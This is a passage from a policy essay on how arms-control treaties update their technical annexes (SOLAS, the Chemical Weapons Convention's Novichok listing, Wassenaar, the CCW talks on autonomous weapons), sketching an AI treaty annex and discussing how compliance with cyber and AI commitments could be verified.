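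The 1974 version of SOLAS introduced tacit acceptance, which treats silence as consent. For most of the technical annexes, an amendment becomes binding after a set period, normally two years and never less than one, unless objections come from more than a third of governments or from governments that together have at least half of the world's merchant tonnage. Amendments now generally take effect within 18 to 24 months.

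| Method | Example | Who can stop a change |
|---|---|---|
| Full amendment with ratification | SOLAS before 1974 | Governments that simply do nothing |
| Consensus | The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons | Any one party |
| Majority vote | The 1961 UN drug convention, under which a 53-member commission decides which drugs to list | Half of the commission's voting members |
| Tacit acceptance | SOLAS since 1974 | A third of governments, or the owners of half the tonnage |

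A government that objects to a SOLAS amendment is not bound by it, even if the amendment takes effect for everyone else. That is tolerable for rules on lifeboats, but under an arms treaty, a single important state that opted out could make the change pointless for its rivals.

The best precedent for updating a numerical limit is the 1987 Montreal Protocol on chemicals that damage the ozone layer. Its parties can vote to tighten the limits on chemicals it already covers. The vote requires a two-thirds majority that includes a majority of developing countries and a majority of the others. The new limit binds every party about six months later, without ratification. The parties have sped up phase-outs this way several times, in practice always by consensus. Adding a new chemical still requires a full amendment.

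Tacit acceptance does not help when governments cannot agree to adopt a text. In April 2025 an IMO committee approved a "net-zero framework", drafted as a change to an annex of MARPOL, the main treaty on pollution from ships. The framework would set a fuel standard for ships and charge them for excess emissions. That October a group led by the United States and Saudi Arabia blocked its adoption, and IMO (2025) announced that members had agreed to adjourn for a year. Even if supporters had won a vote, states with more than half of registered tonnage could have overturned it by objecting in writing afterwards, according to The Maritime Executive's *IMO Fails to Adopt and Adjourns for One Year the Net-Zero Framework*.

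On 4 December 2026, IMO members postponed the decision a second time, according to World Resources Institute's *Another Delay at IMO Leaves Shipping Industry Without the Certainty It Needs* (2026). They also approved a weaker outline as the basis for further talks, and the measures will now start in 2029 at the earliest instead of 2027 (Carbon Brief, *Deadlocked UN shipping talks yield compromise text that weakens climate regulations*, 2026).

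Part of the dispute was about what an annex may contain. BIMCO (2025), a shipowners' association, reports that several states thought an economic measure went beyond MARPOL's scope, although IMO's lawyers had advised that the parties could include one. Some governments also wanted to replace tacit acceptance with explicit acceptance for this change alone. The argument was still going on a year later, when several delegations maintained that mandatory payments did not belong in the annex, according to Ship & Bunker's *No Net-Zero Framework Vote This Week as IMO Extends MEPC 85* (2026). When a procedure is easy, supporters are tempted to use it for large political decisions, and opponents then attack the procedure as well as the decision.

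### The Chemical Weapons Convention and Novichok

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, handles this split better than any other arms treaty. Its main text defines chemical weapons by purpose, so a state can't escape the ban by inventing a new poison. The definition published by the OPCW, which carries out the convention, covers all toxic chemicals and the ingredients for making them, "except where intended for purposes not prohibited".

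The Annex on Chemicals contains three lists, called schedules, which determine what states must declare and what inspectors may check. According to NACWC's *Fundamental Provisions*, the drafters chose the chemicals for their toxicity, their history in warfare and their commercial usefulness. Schedule 1 lists chemicals with hardly any peaceful use, such as sarin. Schedule 3 includes phosgene, a gas used as a weapon in the First World War that industry now uses in bulk to make plastics.

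Many entries in the annex cover whole families of chemicals. The entry that covers sarin allows for different carbon chains at certain points in the molecule, so a chemist who swaps one of these chains for another still has a listed chemical unless the annex exempts it. A list of forbidden software files would not cover rewritten versions of those files.

*Article XV* of the convention provides two ways to change the treaty. To amend the main text, a third of the parties must first support holding a special conference. A majority of all parties must then vote in favour with nobody against, and every state that voted in favour must ratify the result. Changes to the schedules, and to most other annex provisions on technical or administrative matters, follow a simpler route:

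1. A party sends its proposal to the OPCW's Director-General, who circulates it and has 60 days to evaluate it.
2. The Executive Council, a body of 41 states, recommends adoption or rejection within 90 days of receiving the proposal.
3. All parties then have 90 days to object. If nobody does, the recommendation stands.
4. If somebody objects, the full Conference of the parties decides at its next session, by a two-thirds vote if it cannot reach consensus.
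5. An approved change binds every party 180 days after the Director-General announces it, unless the Council or Conference chooses another period.

Under the simplified procedure, an unopposed change takes about 360 days if everyone uses all the time allowed. A single objection delays a change but cannot block it. Parties cannot opt out of a change and do not have to ratify it, as OPCW's *Statement by the Director-General in Response to the Adoption of Two Decisions* (2019) confirms. The drafters excluded the rules on challenge inspections, the most intrusive kind, from this procedure.

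The parties first used this route to change the schedules after the poisoning of Sergei Skripal, a former Russian spy, and his daughter Yulia in Salisbury, England. The poison was a Novichok, one of a group of nerve agents the Soviet Union developed during the Cold War, and no schedule listed it. The two decisions in Canada Treaty Series' *Amendments to the Convention on the Prohibition of the Development, Production, Stockpiling* (2023) set out most of the steps. CWC CSP-24 Report's *The 24th Conference of States Parties* (2019), a daily account by the observer Richard Guthrie, identifies the objectors.

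| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| 4 March 2018 | The Salisbury attack |
| 16 October 2018 | Canada, the Netherlands and the United States propose listing two families of chemicals |
| 29 November 2018 | Russia proposes five families of its own |
| 14 January 2019 | The Council recommends the first proposal |
| 25 February 2019 | The Council declines to adopt Russia's |
| 9 April 2019 | Russia objects to the first result and Burundi to the second |
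| 24 September 2019 | Russia submits a revised proposal |
| 27 November 2019 | The Conference adopts both proposals by consensus |
| 10 December 2019 | The Director-General notifies the parties |
| 7 June 2020 | The changes bind all parties |

The process took 600 days from the first proposal to the last step. The decision took a few seconds and ended in spontaneous applause, according to Guthrie's later daily account, *Conclusion of the general debate* (2019). Kimball, in *CWC States Update List of Banned Chemicals*, attributes Russia's change of position to the other states' acceptance of its own proposal. The voting rule probably also helped. Britain had blamed Russia for the attack, and under a strict consensus rule Russia could have blocked the listing indefinitely. Here it could only delay the decision and might then lose a two-thirds vote, so it had more to gain from a trade than from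 continued opposition.

Twenty months is slow, but the delay did little legal damage. The ban never depended on the annex, so it applied even if the annex lagged decades behind the chemistry. Chemistry World points out that the use of Novichok in Salisbury already broke the convention, as did the use in Syria of chlorine, which is not on the schedules either. Listing the agents gave inspectors the right to monitor the small amounts, down to milligrams, that states may keep for permitted purposes.

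### When a list names software

The Wassenaar Arrangement has already tried this approach with software. Founded in 1996, it is a voluntary group of 42 states that agree on lists of weapons and dual-use goods and control exports of them under their own laws. The members change the lists by consensus. The Stimson Center's *Reimagining Cyber Arms Control* examines what happened when they added hacking tools.

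From about 2010, journalists and activists found that European companies were selling surveillance software to repressive governments. In December 2013, for humanitarian reasons, the Wassenaar Arrangement adopted a proposal from France and Britain to add controls related to "intrusion software" to its dual-use list. It defined intrusion software roughly as software that can avoid detection or defeat a computer's protections, and that extracts or changes data or makes a program run instructions supplied from outside. The controls covered the software used to create, deliver or operate intrusion software, and the technical knowledge needed to develop it. They did not cover intrusion software itself, because a victim carrying an infected phone across a border would then have been an exporter.

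That description also fits the daily work of people who defend computers. Security firms break into their clients' networks, with permission, to find weak points. A researcher who discovers a flaw often writes a small exploit to prove it is real and sends it to the software's maker, who may be in another country. Read literally, the new entry could require the researcher to get a government licence before sending it, and the flaw would remain unfixed while officials considered the application.

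Most researchers noticed the problem only in 2015, when the United States proposed rules to put the entry into effect. American officials made matters worse by indicating that they might use the controls to regulate the trade in zero-days. That year HP withdrew as a sponsor of a hacking contest in Tokyo because moving newly found flaws across borders was legally difficult. Much of the threatened harm never happened, because the United States shelved its proposal. Technology companies and researchers had objected to it, together with human rights groups that had originally wanted the exports stopped. The Stimson Center partly blames governments for not consulting enough technical experts.

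The group narrowed the entry in 2016 and 2017. The main change, in December 2017, exempted the exchange of technical knowledge for reporting flaws and responding to attacks. This fixed most of the problem for researchers, four years after it arose. But the exemption also made the control depend on why someone sends an exploit, which an official can't tell from the code. A list that names a nerve agent avoids this difficulty because a laboratory can identify the molecule whatever its owner intends.

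Even a well-drafted software list would now be hard to keep current. New entries require consensus, and the study reports that since 2022 Russia has blocked several, including some on quantum technology. The Netherlands held back a proposal on chip-making equipment because it expected Russia to block that too. Several members have since introduced matching national controls without waiting for the whole group, which avoids the delay but leaves other countries to decide whether to follow.

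The Stimson Center therefore recommends regulating behaviour and outcomes instead of technologies, and cites the Arms Trade Treaty of 2013 as a partial model. That treaty covers conventional weapons, but many of its rules depend on the exporter's judgement of how the buyer will use them. A state may not approve a sale if it knows that the buyer would use the weapons for genocide or attacks on civilians, and it must assess the risk of other serious abuses. Under a similar rule for hacking tools, governments would consider who is buying and what they are likely to do, so nobody would have to settle whether a testing tool is a weapon. The drawback is that each government judges its own sales and the treaty has no enforcement mechanism. Critics accuse some parties of continuing to arm buyers who are likely to commit violations.

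### Autonomous weapons and the missing protocol

The most ambitious attempt to add rules on AI to an existing arms treaty is taking place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), which governments agreed in 1980 and 128 states have joined. The convention itself contains little more than definitions and procedures. The restrictions are in five protocols:

- Protocol I (1980): weapons whose fragments X-rays cannot detect in the body
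- Protocol II (1980, strengthened in 1996): mines and booby traps
- Protocol III (1980): incendiary weapons
- Protocol IV (1995): blinding lasers
- Protocol V (2003): unexploded munitions left after a war

Campaigners on autonomous weapons cite the laser protocol more than any other, because governments adopted it before any army had used blinding lasers on a large scale. It prohibits laser weapons "specifically designed" to cause permanent blindness, which it defines as vision worse than 20/200 in both eyes. Armies kept the lasers they valued most, those for measuring distances and guiding bombs, and the protocol does not prohibit accidental blinding by these lasers. Blinding lasers had few defenders once the United States dropped its opposition to a ban in 1995, and other weapons could do the same military job.

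Autonomous weapons, which identify, select and attack targets without human intervention, are much more valuable to the armed forces developing them. Because these weapons range from old missile-defence guns to drones that hunt people, many states favour a two-tier approach. The first tier would ban systems that nobody can use in line with the laws of war, for example because their effects are unpredictable. The second would permit the rest under conditions, such as limits on target types and on the area and duration of an attack, so that a commander can foresee what the weapon will do. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) would also ban autonomous weapons that target people.

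In 2023 the parties told a group of experts to "further consider and formulate, by consensus, a set of elements of an instrument". Under a Dutch chair, the group drafted what is known as the rolling text. In September 2025 Brazil said on behalf of 42 countries that the draft was a sufficient basis for negotiations, and a year later more than 70 countries held this view, according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026).

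The decision fell to the CCW's Review Conference in Geneva from 16 to 21 November 2026. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama led the states that wanted a binding protocol. A campaign group, Stop Killer Robots, counted 98 states that supported a binding instrument or were open to negotiating one. Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, followed the wording through the final nights:

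| When | Proposed task | What changed |
|---|---|---|
| Early in the week | Negotiate a legally binding protocol by 2028 | The starting point, with majority support |
| Thursday evening | The same, with "consider and formulate" and "instrument or instruments" as alternatives | Every important word was now in dispute |
| Friday afternoon | Negotiate a "framework protocol" that would mainly codify existing law | New rules only "where appropriate" |
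| Friday night | An instrument with "binding and non-binding elements" | No promise of a protocol |
| Saturday, about 2:00 | "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions" | No mention of binding force |
| Saturday, by 3:30 | "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" | No "negotiate" and no "prohibitions and restrictions" |

The experts will work on this instrument in 2027 and 2028 and recommend whether it should be binding. Løvold, who favours a treaty, calls the result non-committal. Julien Thöni, the Swiss ambassador who chaired the conference, defended it as a "significant step forward", while the ICRC regretted the lack of a clear mandate to negotiate binding rules (JURIST).

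The verb probably matters less than the fight over it suggests. In 2019 the UN General Assembly asked a committee to "elaborate" a convention on cybercrime, a project Russia itself had sponsored, and the Assembly adopted the treaty in 2024. But the cybercrime committee knew it was writing a convention and could vote, while the CCW experts don't know what kind of document they are writing or how to finish it if one state refuses.

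The United States and Russia gave different reasons. The United States argued in a 2018 working paper, *Humanitarian Benefits of Emerging Technologies in the Area of Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems*, that automation can make attacks more accurate and spare civilians. In 2021 its delegate proposed a non-binding code of conduct instead of a treaty, and in Geneva it again preferred voluntary norms. Russia maintained that the existing laws of war already govern these weapons. It cited its own 2024 working paper, in which it argued for balancing humanitarian concerns with states' defence interests and for keeping the discussion under the consensus rule. Løvold also heard that the Russian delegation said it had no instructions to accept any negotiations.

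The American point about accuracy is a good argument against a total ban but a weaker one against two tiers, since the second tier would let states keep the more accurate weapons. Russia is right that the laws of war apply, for instance by requiring an attacker to distinguish soldiers from civilians even when a machine chooses the target. But they do not settle how much a person must know or decide before a machine attacks, which is what the majority wants to write down. States could have made the same objection to the laser protocol, because the laws of war already prohibited unnecessary suffering.

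### Leaving the forum

Governments whose draft treaty is blocked by a veto can take it to another forum. The Arms Trade Treaty is the mildest example. The United States, Russia and a few others prevented consensus at a UN conference in 2012, and a second conference failed in March 2013. Supporters then took the draft to the General Assembly, which adopted it on 2 April by 154 votes to 3, with 23 abstentions. Russia, India and Saudi Arabia have not joined, and the United States signed but never ratified it.

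The Oslo Process on cluster munitions broke more completely with the CCW. These weapons scatter small bombs over a wide area, and many fail to explode on landing but can go off later when somebody picks them up. In 2007, after years of deadlock in the CCW, Norway and its partners began separate talks. Wan, Tefera and colleagues identify four differences in *What 80 Years of Arms Control Teaches Us About Military AI*: participants had to commit to the goal before joining, they set a two-year deadline, they allowed voting, and campaign groups took part alongside governments. The talks produced the Convention on Cluster Munitions in May 2008, and Wan and colleagues count 111 states that have signed it.

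The United States, Russia and China have not joined the Convention on Cluster Munitions, and Russia and Ukraine have both used these weapons in their war. The United States sent some of its own to Ukraine in 2023. In March 2025 Lithuania became the first country to leave the convention, because it feared a Russian attack. Negotiating the ban outside the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) also made agreement within the CCW harder. In 2011 the United States and Russia backed a weaker CCW protocol that would have banned only older cluster munitions. States from the Oslo Process, which had produced the separate ban, helped to defeat the protocol because they thought it would legitimise newer cluster munitions.

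Wan and colleagues think the convention has nonetheless made using these weapons damaging to a user's reputation, and they recommend the same method for autonomous weapons. Textron's decision is some evidence for this. The company, the last American manufacturer of cluster munitions, stopped making them in 2016, partly because political opposition had made foreign sales hard to approve. But reputational pressure works only when others can see the offence. Anyone can photograph unexploded bomblets in a field, while a drone that chose its own target leaves the same wreckage as one with a human pilot. An Oslo-style treaty on autonomous weapons could still bind many armies that buy such weapons and settle a definition for others to adopt, but it would do little to restrain the countries with the most advanced systems, at least at first.

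### A sketch of an AI annex

Suppose that a group of states including the United States and China wanted a treaty on advanced AI with an annex that could keep up. One possible design combines parts of the treaties above:

| Part | Design | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Main text | Bans a few uses by purpose, such as letting AI launch nuclear weapons or using it to make biological ones. Parties must secure and report models that meet the annex's criteria. | Parties disagree about purpose, as they do about cyber weapons |
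| Annex | A training-compute threshold with its counting rule, descriptions of dangerous capabilities, and a list of incidents to report | A description is too broad and catches defenders, as in Wassenaar |
| Proposals | From any party or a standing panel of scientists | The panel depends on the companies for its knowledge |
| Adoption | Automatic unless a party objects, then a two-thirds vote that must include both the United States and China | Either one blocks everything |
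| Speed | 14 days to evaluate, 30 to object, 30 more for any vote, and 60 before the change binds | Governments have no time to change their own laws |
| Deadlock | The compute threshold falls on a fixed schedule unless the parties vote to stop it | The schedule is wrong, and harmless models fill the reports |

For example, the panel might propose a new entry on 1 March for models that can break into industrial control systems without human help. It would publish its evaluation by 15 March, and parties would have until 14 April to object. If none did, the entry would bind all parties on 13 June, 104 days after the proposal. If any party objected, a vote by 14 May would move the date to 13 July.

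That is more than five times as fast as the Novichok listing. Epoch AI's best guess is that the compute needed for a given result falls tenfold a year. At that rate, a fixed threshold would loosen about 44-fold in 600 days but only about twofold in 104. But GPT-6.2 Astra followed GPT-6 Astra by about two months, so a new model could appear and be replaced before the annex was updated. The bans in the main text therefore have to apply to models that no annex describes, as with nerve agents.

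The voting rule is the hardest part to design. Copying the SOLAS rule, with computing capacity in place of tonnage, would let the United States block any change alone, because it has most of the world's AI capacity, but would not give China the same power. China would be unlikely to accept that, and neither government would let a majority of smaller states rewrite its obligations. Giving both a veto would make the treaty possible to sign but could lead to the kind of deadlock over the annex that has stopped the CCW and Wassenaar.

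The automatic schedule is meant to limit the damage from deadlock. In most treaties a deadlock preserves the old number, which favours states that want weaker rules. Under this schedule the threshold keeps falling during a deadlock, so a state that wants to stop it has to persuade the others. States would probably accept this only because crossing the threshold leads to reports and better security, not to the ban in MIRI's draft treaty.

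Publishing the annex would give other developers something to aim for, because it would precisely describe dangerous capabilities or the tests that reveal them. The chemical schedules carry this risk to a lesser degree. The parties could keep the tests secret and publish only general descriptions, but smaller states would then have to trust a list they couldn't read, and companies wouldn't know exactly what they had to report.

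Finally, an annex binds governments, but companies train most of the models. The Chemical Weapons Convention allows 180 days before an annex change takes effect, partly to give states time to adjust their regulations. With only 60 days, each party would need to pass a law in advance that automatically applies the current annex to its companies. Some legislatures would refuse to let a foreign panel and a diplomatic vote change their domestic law. In those countries, the new entry would bind the state on 13 June but its AI companies only months later, if at all.

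## Checking compliance when there is nothing to count

An up-to-date annex is of little use unless each party can tell whether the others are obeying it. In early 1963, the United States and the Soviet Union disagreed about how much checking was enough while negotiating a ban on all nuclear tests. Seismometers could detect underground explosions but could not always tell them from earthquakes, so Washington wanted inspectors to visit the sites of some suspicious tremors. Moscow offered three visits a year and Washington asked for seven. Daley (2026) argues in *Proving the Negative* that these numbers reflected how much uncertainty each government was willing to accept, and that neither came from the science.

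### Three inspections or seven

The number of yearly inspections the United States wanted had been falling for some time. In *Letter to Chairman Khrushchev on Nuclear Testing*, Kennedy (1963) wrote that it had dropped from between 12 and 20 to between eight and ten. The American negotiator, Arthur Dean, had attributed the drop to progress in seismology, according to the State Department's *Disto 1129 from Geneva, March 11*.

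But officials with the same scientific evidence disagreed about how many inspections it required. The State Department's *Memorandum of NSC Meeting, July 27* shows that Kennedy's science adviser, Jerome Wiesner, thought in 1962 that six to nine would be satisfactory. In early February 1963, official policy still called for ten, while William Foster, who ran the American disarmament agency, thought six acceptable. TIME's *World Test Ban Chronology* records that Washington lowered its demand to seven that month.

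Foster told John McCone, the head of the CIA, that he expected 40 to 50 unexplained tremors a year in the Soviet Union and thought intelligence might explain up to half of them. They also discussed a new American bomb design that would need six or eight tests to become even a weapon of limited effectiveness. McCone's notes on the conversation are in the State Department's *Memorandum for the File*.

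These figures can go into the formula for random inspections. Suppose 25 tremors a year remained unexplained and six of them were secret tests. Three random inspections would have a 58% chance of catching at least one test, and seven would have a 90% chance. If only one tremor were a secret test, the chances would be 12% and 28%. Real inspectors would have improved the odds by picking the most suspicious tremors. But Foster thought an explosion of up to 10 or 20 kilotons in tuff, a soft volcanic rock, might escape detection altogether.

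Seismologists can't determine whether 58% is enough. Foster's staff thought the Soviet Union could probably hide one small test, or a few, but not a series that mattered. McCone feared that the treaty would stop American weapons from improving without guaranteeing that Soviet ones stopped too. *AI Verification* (Mittelsteadt, 2021) quotes a standard from Paul Nitze, a former American defence official, that is close to Foster's view: a state should be able to detect any militarily significant violation "in time to respond effectively". Governments still have to decide which violations are significant.

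On 15 July 1963 Khrushchev withdrew the offer of inspections, according to the State Department's *Editorial Note*. The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain then banned tests in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water, but not underground.

Commitments on cyber operations and AI raise the same question about how much is enough, but they call for different observations:

| Commitment | Example | What someone must observe | What is easiest to miss |
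|---|---|---|---|
| An act | Not shutting off another country's power | The damage, and who caused it | Preparations that have done no damage yet |
| A process | A person approves each attack | How the decision was made | Approval without real judgement |
| A declaration to other parties | Reporting AI incidents | The report, and the events it should cover | Whatever the state left out |
| A quantity of computation | Staying under a training threshold | The chips, and what they were doing | Undeclared chips |

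### Working out who carried out a cyberattack

Checking compliance with a rule against cyberattacks mostly means establishing who carried out an attack, which is called attribution. The 2022 attack on the American satellite company Viasat is a good example because so much of the evidence became public.

1. **The damage.** On 24 February, about an hour before Russia invaded Ukraine, tens of thousands of modems on Viasat's KA-SAT network stopped working across Europe. A German manufacturer lost remote contact with some 5,800 wind turbines, although they kept turning.
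2. **The route.** On 30 March Viasat reported that the intruders had come in through a badly configured system for remote access. They had reached the part of the network that manages customers' modems and sent genuine management commands that overwrote the modems' memory.
3. **The tools.** The next day the security company SentinelOne described AcidRain, a program for wiping modems that somebody in Italy had uploaded to a public malware database. It resembled part of an earlier program that the US government had linked to Russian military intelligence. SentinelOne had only medium confidence in the connection.
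4. **The motive and the secret evidence.** Ukraine's armed forces used the network, so Russia had an obvious reason to attack it that morning. Governments could add their own intelligence, which they did not publish.
5. **The decision to accuse.** On 10 May the European Union, Britain, the United States and several other countries named Russia. Britain's cybersecurity agency called Russian responsibility "almost certain".

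No single piece of public evidence is conclusive. Hackers can imitate each other's code, and the timing is circumstantial. The case is persuasive because the pieces are consistent with each other and no other suspect fits them nearly as well.

The accusation came 75 days after the attack. The Washington Post had reported on 24 March that American analysts already blamed Russian military intelligence. If that was right, governments spent the last seven weeks largely on deciding what to say and coordinating it with allies. The announcement brought no new penalty for the attack, though the EU said it was considering further steps. Russia was already under heavy sanctions for the invasion.

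Identifying the attacker also didn't settle whether the attack broke a rule. The UN norm on critical infrastructure covers only acts contrary to international law, and in a war an attacker may target communications that the enemy's army uses. The accusing governments had a better argument about the harm to the foreign customers and the wind turbines. And this was an easy case, with visible damage, an obvious beneficiary and a victim that published its findings. Investigators have much less evidence when a state's hackers quietly keep access to a power company's network, as Volt Typhoon did.

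### Checking whether AI controls a weapon

To be certain that AI can't fire a drone's missiles, inspectors would seem to need access to all of the drone's software, which no air force would give them. Mittelsteadt, writing for the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University, suggests a way to check that requires less access.

The drone's makers would divide it into two kinds of zone. Inspectors could examine the hardware and code of a "verification zone", such as the subsystem that releases weapons. Everything secret would go into "quarantine zones", which inspectors couldn't open and would assume to contain AI. Inspectors would then trace where the weapons subsystem gets its instructions. The drone would pass only if every order to fire had to come from a verification zone that a person controls.

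The makers could separate the zones physically, with no connection between them, or put a checkpoint between them. A checkpoint is a short program that accepts only certain instructions from certain sources. It might let a navigation AI send target coordinates but block it from sending the order to fire. The program could be simple enough for an inspector to read. But most existing weapons are too interconnected to divide this way, and a checkpoint could slow a weapon down.

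Inspectors could also look for specialised AI chips, which would reveal less than reading code. Mittelsteadt recommends this only as a first pass, since a small drone can run AI on an ordinary processor. The test has become weaker since 2021 because many ordinary processors now include AI circuits.

An inspection proves little once someone changes the software, so Mittelsteadt proposes two ways to detect changes. The first is a cryptographic hash, a short string of characters calculated from the code. The same code always gives the same hash, a tiny change gives a completely different one, and nobody can work backwards from the hash to the code. Inspectors could therefore store the hash without learning any secrets and compare it with a new one at the next visit.

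The second uses the faint radio emissions from running electronics. A sensor would learn the drone's normal pattern and raise an alarm if it changed. In research funded by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, a similar method detected malware more than 99% of the time. But ageing circuits, power lines and radar jamming can also change the pattern, and nobody has built such a sensor for treaty inspections.

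Both methods show that something has changed, but not whether the change matters. Armed forces update their software constantly, and both methods would flag every update. Inspectors would also have to confirm that the drone runs the same code they hashed.

Even if everything worked, a checkpoint would establish only that the order came from a person's console, which falls well short of useful human involvement. Wan and colleagues describe an American missile strike that destroyed a school in Minab, Iran, on 28 February 2026. Iranian authorities counted 168 dead, most of them children. According to a Military Times investigation they cite, the likely cause was that an AI targeting system had used old data that still listed the school as a military compound. The people relying on the system did not know the listing was out of date, so a checkpoint that required a human order would not have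 stopped the strike.

An inspector checking human judgement would need records of what the officer saw, how long the decision took and how often officers rejected the computer's advice. Help Net Security's *Proving what a military AI model will do is the real problem* suggests that states first agree on what to share, including logs, code and training data, with privacy protections. Armed forces would be very reluctant to share wartime logs, because the logs show how they find their targets.

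An exercise would be less sensitive. Inspectors could slip false recommendations into a simulated operation, for example by labelling a school as a barracks, and count how many the officers rejected. This would show whether the officers could catch such mistakes, though not whether their commanders would give them time to do so in a war.

### When better monitoring reveals more secrets

For large training runs, the evidence is physical and much easier to find. Daley considers an agreement in which the United States and China would each declare in advance any run above a set amount of computation and let the other monitor it. Neither would have to stop its runs. The agreement would aim to prevent surprises, which is worth something only if neither side expects a small lead to become permanent. Daley assumes this condition holds but doesn't claim to have shown it.

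Coe and Vaynman's trade-off between transparency and security applies here too, but Daley argues that in AI the two sides of it feed each other:

1. Each government fears that monitoring will expose its secrets, so it restricts what it shares.
2. With less data, its rival is less certain that it is complying.
3. Opponents of the agreement use this uncertainty to demand a higher standard of proof.
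4. The higher standard requires more intrusive monitoring, which makes the original fear worse.

Better technology doesn't necessarily help, because a program that can spot a forbidden training run in a stream of chip records can also use those records to work out how often a laboratory starts new experiments or how reliable a country's computers are. The rival can also store the records and analyse them again five years later with better AI, so a cautious government has to consider what its data may reveal in the future.

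Suppose a monitor needs ten kinds of record to be confident, and the inspected state will share up to twelve, so a deal is possible. Better analysis then lets the monitor manage with six, but the inspected state realises how much each record reveals and will share only five, so a deal is no longer possible. If the state had still been willing to share eight, the same improvement would have made a deal easier. Daley makes a good case that better analysis can prevent a deal, but has no measurements to show that this is the more likely outcome.

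Daley's main proposed remedy is "filterability". Engineers would design the monitoring to show whether a state is complying and reveal as little else as possible, and the inspected state could check what the monitors had collected and kept. Researchers have measured and reduced leaks of extra information in six narrow tasks, but not against a hostile intelligence service. No design can stop the rival from combining what it learns with satellite images and stolen documents.

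Daley also wants both sides to start testing such systems before they take up fixed positions. Scientists from many countries did this for nuclear tests, and their methods later went into the 1996 treaty banning all such tests, but the work took two decades.

### Checking civilian programmes and checking rivals

People who want an "IAEA for AI" often have two different jobs in mind. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that a country is not diverting material from civilian nuclear plants to weapons. American and Soviet inspectors checked whether the other side was keeping to limits on weapons it openly had. *Trust, but P(verify)* (Panda and McKeon, 2026) criticizes AI researchers for confusing the two.

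The Stimson Center sums up the difference in two mottoes, "trust but verify" for the superpowers and "never trust, just verify" for civilian inspections.

The IAEA has a well-defined task. It tries to detect the loss of a "significant quantity" of material, which is 8 kilograms for plutonium, before a state could make a bomb. Checks between rivals have no standard form. Under the INF Treaty, inspectors were stationed at a factory gate, while the network that detects nuclear tests operates entirely from a distance.

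The distinction affects what an AI agency could do. IAEA-style inspectors could visit declared data centres and check that companies had not diverted computing power from serving customers to a banned training run, perhaps using the compute disclosures that some researchers have proposed. Such inspections would suit countries that had agreed not to build the most advanced AI. The United States and China have not agreed to this, and each would want to know about the other's military projects, which civilian inspectors would not cover. An agreement between them would need its own rules on access. Panda and McKeon expect the main obstacles to be political, as they were for nuclear weapons.

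### How often past agreements had any oversight

Wan and colleagues reviewed 128 arms control agreements, dating from 1817 to 2021, and found that nearly 40% had no oversight. The agreements came from a database at the Alva Myrdal Centre, a disarmament research centre at Uppsala University. Agreements without oversight were the largest of four groups. In the group with the most oversight, an independent body can verify what states report. In the second, states report on themselves, and in the third they only consult each other about concerns.

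In *Trust but Quantify*, a second team at the same workshop (Wan, Miars and colleagues) scored the strength of verification in 31 agreements from 0 to 100, based on six features. The number of verification methods and the depth of inspectors' access counted most, followed by whether inspections start automatically and how much of a weapon's life they cover. The independence of the inspectors and rules on satellites and other national means of verification counted least.

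| Agreement | Score |
|---|---|
| START I | 59 |
| New START | 57 |
| INF Treaty | 54 |
| 2015 Iran nuclear deal | 49 |
| Open Skies Treaty, on observation flights | 36 |
| Biological Weapons Convention | 19 |
| Antarctic Treaty | 17 |
| Seabed Treaty, against nuclear weapons on the ocean floor | 14 |

Agreements on high-risk weapons scored about 14 points higher on average than those on low-risk ones, but there were large exceptions. The researchers attributed the exceptions to politics. Washington and Moscow both wanted strict checks and could insist on them, which is rarer when many states negotiate.

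Neither result shows whether states complied. The naval treaties of the 1920s operated without inspections. No state is known to have put nuclear weapons on the seabed, perhaps because none had much interest in doing so. The Soviet Union, by contrast, ran a huge secret biological weapons programme after joining the Biological Weapons Convention. States also tend to demand inspections where they expect cheating, so a simple comparison of compliance with and without oversight would mislead. Without oversight, an agreement produces no evidence of compliance, so parties have to get that evidence elsewhere, if they can.

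The scores also need careful interpretation, because they seem to depend more on how many institutions and procedures a treaty has than on how likely it is to catch a violation. The Antarctic Treaty scores near the bottom even though it lets observers from its leading members go anywhere in Antarctica at any time. Both studies came out of a two-day event in April 2026, so they are more useful as an initial overview than as a basis for choosing a design.

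### Whether a treaty would bind only the honest side

In the National Institute for Public Policy's *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would Be a Disastrous Mistake*, Dodge and Hochberg (2026) revive McCone's worry of 1963, warning that China would cheat on an AI treaty while the United States obeyed it.

Dodge and Hochberg don't think inspections could correct this. The same model can write a legal brief and then a phishing campaign, and an inspector would see no difference. (According to a footnote, Anthropic's Claude largely wrote the section with this argument.) Inspections might even help the side that cheats, because it would learn about the honest side's systems while revealing little about its own. They instead want the United States to deny China chips, manufacturing tools and cloud access, and to develop its own AI as fast as possible.

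The phishing example is a strong objection to rules on how a state uses its models, but a much weaker one to limits on large training runs, which need buildings full of chips. Dodge and Hochberg's policy itself depends on tracking those chips. They describe how badly this works at present, with chips smuggled through Singapore and Chinese organisations renting restricted chips from cloud companies. The same evasion would weaken a treaty, but a treaty could put inspectors inside Chinese data centres, which export controls don't do.

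Inspections also exist because rivals expect each other to cheat. *If you can't trust then verify* points out that American inspectors watched a Russian missile factory for two decades, and Russian inspectors watched one in Utah, without either side having to trust the other. *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI* (Wagman, 2026) similarly proposes shared warning signs and enforceable brakes that don't rely on trust.

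The historical cases are less one-sided than Dodge and Hochberg suggest. They acknowledge that other governments knew about Germany's violations of the Treaty of Versailles and lacked the will to act, so better inspections would not have helped. The Soviet Union cheated on the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty by building a large radar near Krasnoyarsk, but American satellites found it in 1983. Moscow admitted the violation in 1989 and agreed to tear the radar down.

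At least some Chinese researchers are interested in verification. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), a paper by Chinese and Western specialists, discusses ways of checking AI commitments through oversight, technical proof and infrastructure. Shih, Song and colleagues say the methods vary in maturity and need more testing, and their paper doesn't commit Beijing to anything.

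Dodge and Hochberg are still right that the United States is more open than China. American journalists, courts and whistleblowers can expose a violation that would stay secret in China. A treaty that relied mainly on companies' own reports would therefore favour China, as would a promise of human involvement that nobody could inspect. Their objection is weakest where both sides must produce the same physical evidence.

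### Responding to a breach

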